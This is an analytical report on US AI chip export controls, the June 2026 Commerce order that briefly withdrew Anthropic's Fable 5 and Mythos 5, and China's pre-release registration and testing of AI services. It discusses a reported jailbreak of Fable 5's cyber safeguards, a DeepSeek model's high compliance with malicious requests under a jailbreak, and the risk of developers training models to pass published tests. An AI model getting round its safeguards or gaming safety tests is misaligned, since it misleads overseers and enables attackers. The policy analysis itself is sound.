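The United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia, the leading maker, designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the *diffusion rule*, which extended the licence requirement to most of the world. The rule exempted about 18 close allies, set quotas for most other countries and covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. BIS says the rule would have "suffocated the global AI industry"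 and alienated allies.

A month earlier the administration had required a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS can impose such a requirement by writing privately to one company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, without the interagency review that a licence application gets. BIS still lists the H20 restriction among its achievements of 2025, but the administration changed its policy that summer, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips it let them sell to China.

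In December 2025 President Trump went further and cleared the H200, a much more powerful chip, for approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the sales. The following month BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), exporters had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, that the buyers screened their own users and that a laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

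Licence records are normally confidential, but a congressional committee published some of them in November 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers to that list only after BIS had approved sales to them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so reviewers did not have that warning in every case.

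Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster while other exporters waited, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The FDA's priority vouchers raised the same concern, that officials who control a queue can favor some applicants over others.

Few of the approved chips reached Chinese data centres, because China has its own permission regime for imports. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial", as ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports. By November several large Chinese companies had each received about 10,000 chips, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the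 quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

This resembles Buchanan and Yoon's car park, where a driver needs permits from two sellers. Washington wanted a share of the price, but Beijing wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. A better offer from Nvidia might therefore not have changed Beijing's answer.

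### Policy, hold-up or both

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told members of Congress on 1 December about his negotiation with President Trump over a share of Nvidia's chip sales to China. Trump asked for 50 per cent, Huang suggested 15, and Huang accepted when Trump settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

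The administration has given reasons for the sales. Huang said the president saw them as an "opportunity for the United States". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in 2025 that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Kessler said controls should change as technology does. Critics think the government traded security for money. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said of the first deal that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". After Huang's testimony, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale".

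The screening conditions on the sale had some connection with the danger, but the payment is much harder to defend on those grounds. An H200 works equally well in a military laboratory whether or not the US government received a quarter of its price. Huang also said Nvidia would pay the same 25 per cent on Blackwell, its newer and more powerful generation, if the government asked, but a charge based on danger would be higher for the stronger chip. The payment therefore fits the definition of hold-up, even if the sale would have been good policy without it.

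One could defend the charge as a royalty, on the grounds that the public bears the risk and should share the profit. That defence suits the second deal better than the first, because the government collects the 25 per cent as a tariff on all eligible chips, which enter the United States from Taiwan before going on to China. A tariff may also avoid the Constitution's ban on export taxes and the Export Control Reform Act's ban on fees for considering a licence application.

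Hold-up usually leads to too few approvals, but giving the government a share of revenue can lead to too many, because it loses money each time it refuses a sale. A 25 per cent share of $2.4 billion in sales is about $600 million. The appeals procedure offers little protection against this, because a department that thought a sale dangerous would ultimately have to appeal to the president, who had negotiated the share himself.

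### What licence reviews miss

Smugglers avoid the licensing process or lie to licensing officials. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. By November the government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). If the charges are true, these cases give a rough minimum for the amount of smuggling, but nobody knows how many chips smugglers moved without being caught.

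Adding another department to the review would do little about this. If an application names a false buyer, every department reviews the same false name, and if the exporter never applies, no department sees the sale. Inspections provide separate evidence, but in fiscal 2025 BIS carried out only 54 checks on buyers before issuing a licence, fewer than two for every 1,000 applications. It carried out another 1,786 after shipment, when the chips may already be gone.

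Detection can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed that June, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Unlike smuggling, renting keeps the chips outside China, and the controls on physical exports did not cover it (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

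BIS closed part of that gap in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, as they would have under the diffusion rule. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests that the White House was no longer leaving chip policy to the bureau.

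### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The controls made computing power harder for Chinese developers to get. Companies would not have sought licences for 3.4 million chips without strong demand, and smuggling on this scale pays only if buyers cannot get enough chips legally. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

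The effect on Chinese models is much less certain. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024, on chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the first controls. Scarcity may have pushed its engineers to use computing power more efficiently, but the company might have done better with more chips. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls, and rented and smuggled chips make it hard to estimate how much computing power they had.

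The controls may also have helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken the market. If so, American companies lost a market because of the controls and could not easily regain it with a later licence. But Beijing was limiting imports at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the sales figures whether Chinese companies preferred domestic chips or had no choice.

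## The 2026 US order that withdrew two Anthropic models, and the review system around it

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against AI models for the first time. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, and that evening the company shut down its two newest models for all customers worldwide. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to submit their models for government testing before release but expressly imposed no licensing requirement.

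### From the May proposals to the June order

White House officials had spent the spring considering stronger powers. Kevin Hassett suggested releasing such models to the public only "after they've been proven safe," much as the FDA treats new drugs. In early May the White House's cyber office was working on a narrower plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed ahead of guardrails.

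Later that month officials briefed companies on a draft order. Under the draft, developers would voluntarily share new models with the government up to 90 days before release, The Information reported. Trump postponed the signing, and the version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Under the final text in the Federal Register, a developer can also ask the government whether its model counts as a covered frontier model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it after the government does. The order sets no limit on how long these partners may have the model before the public does, and no standard that a model must meet. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws.

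The clause disclaiming a licensing requirement limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorises. Another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, so Commerce could still use export law against a model. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner calls the administration's later actions a stark contradiction of the order, though they went against only its apparent purpose and not its wording.

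The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new money and that major developers could decline to take part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, had no role in the order, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

### The letter of 12 June

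Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against its use for hacking, while Mythos 5 went only to a limited group. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an *is-informed letter*, a private notice to one company that a named export now needs a licence. Anthropic could no longer give either model to a foreign national anywhere without the Commerce Department's permission. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

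The licence requirement applied inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. A Canadian engineer in Seattle therefore needed a licence, as did a customer in Toronto and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users, and every mistake could have broken the law, so it shut out Americans as well. The order therefore stopped domestic use of the models, even though Commerce had not claimed any power over domestic use.

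Accounts differ on which law Lutnick used, mainly because some lawyers wrote before they could read the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) pointed to Commerce's power over exports linked to weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and both Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identify the same two provisions in it:

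- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user.

The State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to agree to the is-informed letter, because they review licence applications and such a letter comes before any application. According to S&P Global, Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not required interagency review.

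Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress questioned this in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the statute required before it could treat the models as an emerging technology. Kessler's answer explains how BIS handles these letters but does not settle what the statute requires.

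### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, or its use over the internet as an export. A customer who sends a prompt gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

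Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a rival can send the model vast numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese developers doing this, which is known as *distillation*. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument is enough, because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

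The rule on military intelligence also covers less than Commerce claimed. It applies to listed countries, including China and Russia, whereas the letter applied to all foreign citizens. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for restricting every foreigner on that basis.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. If future shutdowns are as short, the government could keep using a doubtful power without a court ever ruling on it.

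### Two accounts of the danger

Officials acted because they believed outside testers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response and said it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

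A source close to Anthropic gave Fox a different account of the first call, saying that officials offered no details and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that its senior staff had been involved from the start.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, also disputed the danger. The company had reviewed a demonstration that exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without a bypass, and that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of capability. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, unlike a *universal* one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. American and British government testers, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's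 safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, since no developer can yet make perfect safeguards. It argued that if governments recalled models over every narrow failure, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

Anthropic had an obvious incentive to play down the problem. A demonstration shows only the minimum a method can do, and a skilled attacker might have achieved more. But the added danger depended on how the bypassed model compared with models that attackers could already use. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick for that comparison, including whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard.

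Over 80 security specialists and executives, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions. They supported Anthropic's view that the government had overstated the threat, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The signatories knew the field, but their letter was not a test of the bypass, and people who defend computer systems had their own reasons to want the models back.

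Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office the executive order had left out. Anthropic's account is more persuasive on the public evidence, mainly because it includes technical claims that outsiders could check.

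### How Commerce lifted the controls

Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had put appropriate safeguards in place and had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not elaborate on that commitment. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and the list of approved organisations at any time.

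On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Fable returned with tighter limits and routed more requests to weaker models. Users therefore got a somewhat less capable product than the one Anthropic had released on 9 June. Some of that loss may have been justified, but only if the new limits blocked hacking that other models would not have helped with.

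The shutdown lasted 19 days. A formal licence might have taken longer, since BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in fiscal 2025. Anthropic therefore had good reason to negotiate with Lutnick instead, even though an application would have involved the other departments and given the company written reasons for any refusal.

### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration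 had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

No law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased Commerce. If each day of a shutdown harmed a developer three times as much as a day of waiting, because its customers would already be relying on the model, a 19-day shutdown would do as much harm as 57 days of waiting. The developer should then agree to wait 12 days if it thinks that refusing carries more than about a 21 per cent chance of a shutdown. The government could therefore influence the release without sending OpenAI a letter.

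Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process, and said that reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

The request also gave officials influence over who got the model first. A bank or software company with early access can use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers get the same tool, and a security firm can offer customers services that its competitors cannot. The executive order provides for officials and developers to choose early-access partners together. Lutnick's list for Mythos went further by making his approval a legal condition of access.

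### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review process. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day officials told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew little about.

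Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, what thresholds it used or which partners would get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller and open-source developers feared that rules written with a few dominant companies would strengthen those companies' position. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

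The government had good reason to keep parts of the framework secret. If it published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and attackers might learn which weaknesses officials considered most serious. These risks do not justify hiding how long a review may last, who makes the decision or how a developer can contest it. Without knowing these rules, a company planning a release has to guess or hire someone with contacts in the administration, as some chip exporters did to learn the status of their applications.

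The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and still had not by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its release, and if American rules excluded them, the US government would lose an independent check on its own tests.

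### The September accord and the position in December

By autumn President Trump was stressing self-regulation. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to "self-police", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The same day, he promised that the government would not limit AI development.

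A White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to recommend how the government should handle advanced AI, so its work should run until about mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) writes in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

In early December the task force agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. Each of the six companies pledged to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board review. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

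The accord adds reviewers but no new veto point outside the companies. An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw reports it to a committee of the developer's board, which can delay the release or let it go ahead. The developer also chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The audits could still help when managers want to learn about problems. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, so at least one company was willing to stop a release itself.

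The Commerce Department keeps the power it claimed in June. The accord did not change export law, so a developer can follow the accord in full and still receive an "is-informed" letter.

### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He considers the framework "voluntary" in name only, because the action against Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer.

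The Cato Institute also calls the system "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than a formal one. It opposes an FDA for AI, which it expects would be slow and open to political pressure. But a regulator created by Congress would have to give public reasons, base its decisions on specific risks and hear appeals. Anthropic had to negotiate privately over evidence that it says the government presented only verbally.

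The administration's formal position consists of the disclaimer in the executive order and Trump's promise not to restrict the technology. Unlike a new drug, a model can go on sale if officials do nothing.

The United States had a true permission regime for only two models, and for less than three weeks. GPT-5.6 never legally needed approval, although OpenAI behaved as if it did. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treated the two leading developers in June and early July. It fits the months since then less well, because one clearance and one reversal do not establish that every new model needs permission. The system is more accurately described as a veto that one official can use at any time without a published standard, which makes careful developers ask first.

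Cato's comparison is strongest on accountability. The FDA has to offer a drug company a hearing, and a company it turns down at least learns why. But the FDA's statutory process did not prevent the approval of aducanumab or suspicions of favouritism over the priority vouchers. A formal regime would also make every covered model wait, whereas the informal one has visibly delayed only a few. Anthropic took a position between the two, saying that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Members of Congress have since introduced bills to create such a power.

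### Danger, delay and room for retaliation

The episode provides little evidence that the government caught a serious danger. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and the Cato Institute complained that the public never learned what had made the models too dangerous or what later made them safe enough. The new safeguards may have fixed a real weakness or given both sides a way to end the dispute. In either case, pre-release review had not prevented the problem. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards for weeks, yet officials acted only after other companies reported a bypass.

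Commerce did act fast, stopping both models three days after release. That speed would be a great advantage in a real emergency. The order worked only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

The 19-day delay was short by the standards of other regimes, but it would use up about a tenth of a six-month lead over competitors. Customers who had built products on Fable lost those products without warning. Defenders also lost a tool. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened American allies' cyber capabilities, and even the infrastructure operators on Lutnick's list went two weeks without Mythos. Attackers lost little in that time if, as Anthropic claimed, other public models could do the same things.

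Favouritism is a greater concern than delay. Conner points out that officials could secretly name one political party's national committee a trusted partner but not the other's, or hold back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He presents both as hypothetical. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either, because the government publishes neither its criteria nor its reasons.

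Anthropic had particular cause to suspect retaliation. In February the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and the two sides were still fighting over the label in court. Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting the company, since it had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models. The government also gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties, rather than a request like the one OpenAI received before its launch. An innocent explanation for the difference is that Fable was already on sale, so a request to limit its launch would have come too late.

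Other evidence counts against simple retaliation. Amazon and other companies raised the technical concern, the government restricted OpenAI's release as well, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks while the Pentagon dispute continued. Bad feeling may still have made officials less patient. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business complained of damaged trust as well as a technical flaw, and one department could act on that complaint and cause a worldwide shutdown without anyone else's agreement.

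## China's registration of AI services before public release

China also reviews AI before release, but under published rules that apply to far more companies. Since August 2023, companies have in practice had to register a chatbot or image generator with the government before offering it to the Chinese public. By 31 October 2026, officials had registered 1,245 services, according to the latest notice from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

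### Why companies treat a filing as approval

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. An older rule applied the same phrase to forums, blogs and livestreams, and lawyers generally assume the phrase covers any chatbot open to the public.

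Read literally, the Measures allow a company to release a service before filing. They call this process *bei'an*, which means a filing, rather than approval, and they mention administrative permits separately. They also refer companies to a 2022 rule on algorithms, which requires filing within ten working days after a service launches. An April 2023 draft of the Measures would have required the assessment before launch, but the final text left out that condition.

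In practice, the regulator set up a separate review for generative AI. The regulator tests each service and issues a registration number, which companies wait for before releasing the service to the public. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) accordingly describes the Measures as mandating evaluation before deployment. State media also call the result "approval", as in China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

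A company that relied on the literal text would take a large risk. Every app must display the name and number of the registered model it uses, which makes unregistered services easy to spot. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service and can have foreign services blocked. The regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign whose targets included unregistered services.

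### From the provincial office to the national list

A typical application goes through five steps:

1. The company tests its own service and writes a safety report.
2. It sends the report to the provincial internet office, along with its test questions, blocked keywords, user agreement and rules for labelling training data.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, tests the service and forwards the application to Beijing.
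4. The national regulator carries out its own review and tests, and issues a number if it is satisfied.
5. The authorities publish the registration. Provinces keep their own lists, and Shanghai's reached 211 services in August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

An app that only calls a registered model needs just a local registration, and 955 apps had one by the end of October. This saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times. A model that goes through the full procedure must satisfy both offices, though the second adds little protection if it asks much the same questions as the first.

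### What the test questions cover

The tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654, which is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It grew out of a 2024 technical document from TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity. That document set these minimums for a company's own assessment:

| Type of question | Questions the company must prepare | Questions in the sample | Result needed |
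|---|---|---|---|
| General safety questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, which a cautious developer might otherwise block altogether.

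The document lists 31 risks. Eight come under "core socialist values" and include inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover unfair business practices, violations of individual rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company needs at least 50 general safety questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the rest, so core socialist values account for 400 of the 1,130 questions with a set subject, or 35 per cent. The share may be higher in practice, as the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that about half of the questions companies prepared for a model to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

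None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. The document told companies to pay attention to such dangers but set no test questions or pass rates for them. Officials may ask about these dangers in their own tests, which they do not publish.

A pass rate of 90 per cent would also be far too low for questions about weapons, where a failure could kill people rather than just embarrass the government. If a model gave useful help with one dangerous request in ten, a person who made ten separate requests would have a 65 per cent chance of getting help at least once.

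In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. One would expect this weakness from this list. The US government had an interest in the result, and the center tested downloaded weights without the filters that a Chinese service may add. But filters don't excuse so large a difference, because anyone can download the weights.

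CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds it unclear whether officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

### How many services pass, and how long they wait

The regulator's notices show that registration has sped up. By June 30, 2026, 988 generative AI services had completed registration, according to *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a report on one of these notices by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

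| End of month | Registered services | New registrations per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 117 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 21 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 23 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 46 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 |

A government can therefore review hundreds of AI services. However, many registrations are for narrow products, such as an AI assistant for a bank or hospital, and checking them for forbidden content takes much less expertise than testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

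The regulator publishes neither waiting times nor the number of applications, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. Chinese lawyers and filing agents commonly quote a wait of three to six months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors what to change and, after months, passed on the second attempt. Companies that have to guess what the regulator wants will probably block more content than the rules require.

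### Whether registration slowed Chinese developers

Registration delayed the first Chinese chatbots. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, more than five months later. For most of that time, the Measures had not taken effect and companies did not yet know what the rules would be. The first group of services opened within 16 days of the Measures taking effect on 15 August.

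Later release dates show little sign of a long delay. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, as an app and as downloadable weights in January 2025. The gap of about four months also had to cover research and training. Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the chip embargo suggests that registration was not DeepSeek's main obstacle, though a Chinese executive has good reason not to criticise his regulator in public.

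Developers do not seem to go through a full review for every update. In September and October 2026 the regulator recorded a change to only one existing registration, although Chinese companies update their models constantly. Some companies may register a major new version as a new service. If they don't, a much more capable model could replace the one officials tested, which would matter little for political content but a great deal for hacking.

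Apple waited far longer than most Chinese companies. The press reported in February 2025 that Apple and Alibaba had submitted Apple's AI features to the regulator, but approval came only in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as the reported partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that trade tensions with Washington had stalled the application. If that is right, most of the 17-month wait had nothing to do with product safety. The delay would count as hold-up if Beijing wanted an American concession in return for approval, but no specific demand has become public. Because Apple needed a Chinese partner, domestic developers also gained business that might otherwise have gone to Apple's American suppliers.

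### Internal use and open weights

The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore use a model of any capability for its own research without registering it.

The Measures are harder to apply to open weights because they regulate services and do not mention weights. A company that runs a public chatbot on downloaded weights clearly provides a service, but a developer that only uploads the weights may not. Officials could therefore test the chatbot carefully while anyone can download the underlying model and remove its safeguards.

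In May 2026, Chinese legal experts discussed a way to close this gap, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Developers would be barred from publishing the most sensitive frontier models, or would be allowed to offer them only inside China. The proposal came from a roundtable that a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised, and was not government policy.

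### New attention to extreme risks

Chinese officials now discuss these dangers much more than they did in 2023, though mostly in documents that do not bind developers. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this a significant evolution but notes the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on content. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) report in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* that TC260 issued a third version in September 2026 and that the regulator warned of biological risks and loss of control around the same time.

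Technical work has stayed closer to everyday problems. A state-led safety benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). TC260 made the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, one of its priorities for 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report proposing eight standards for agents. The report deals mainly with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, but it also suggests limits on how independently an agent can act and ways for people to intervene.

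AI Safety in China points out that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI for the first time but created no new binding duties for developers. The courts may have more effect. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court will hold providers of AI software liable only if they are at fault, but that providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Developers could therefore have to pay for harms that were not tested for during registration.

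### What Beijing decided about its strongest models

In July 2026, three people told Reuters that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence. They had not decided whether to adopt any restrictions or how broad they would be, The Straits Times reported.

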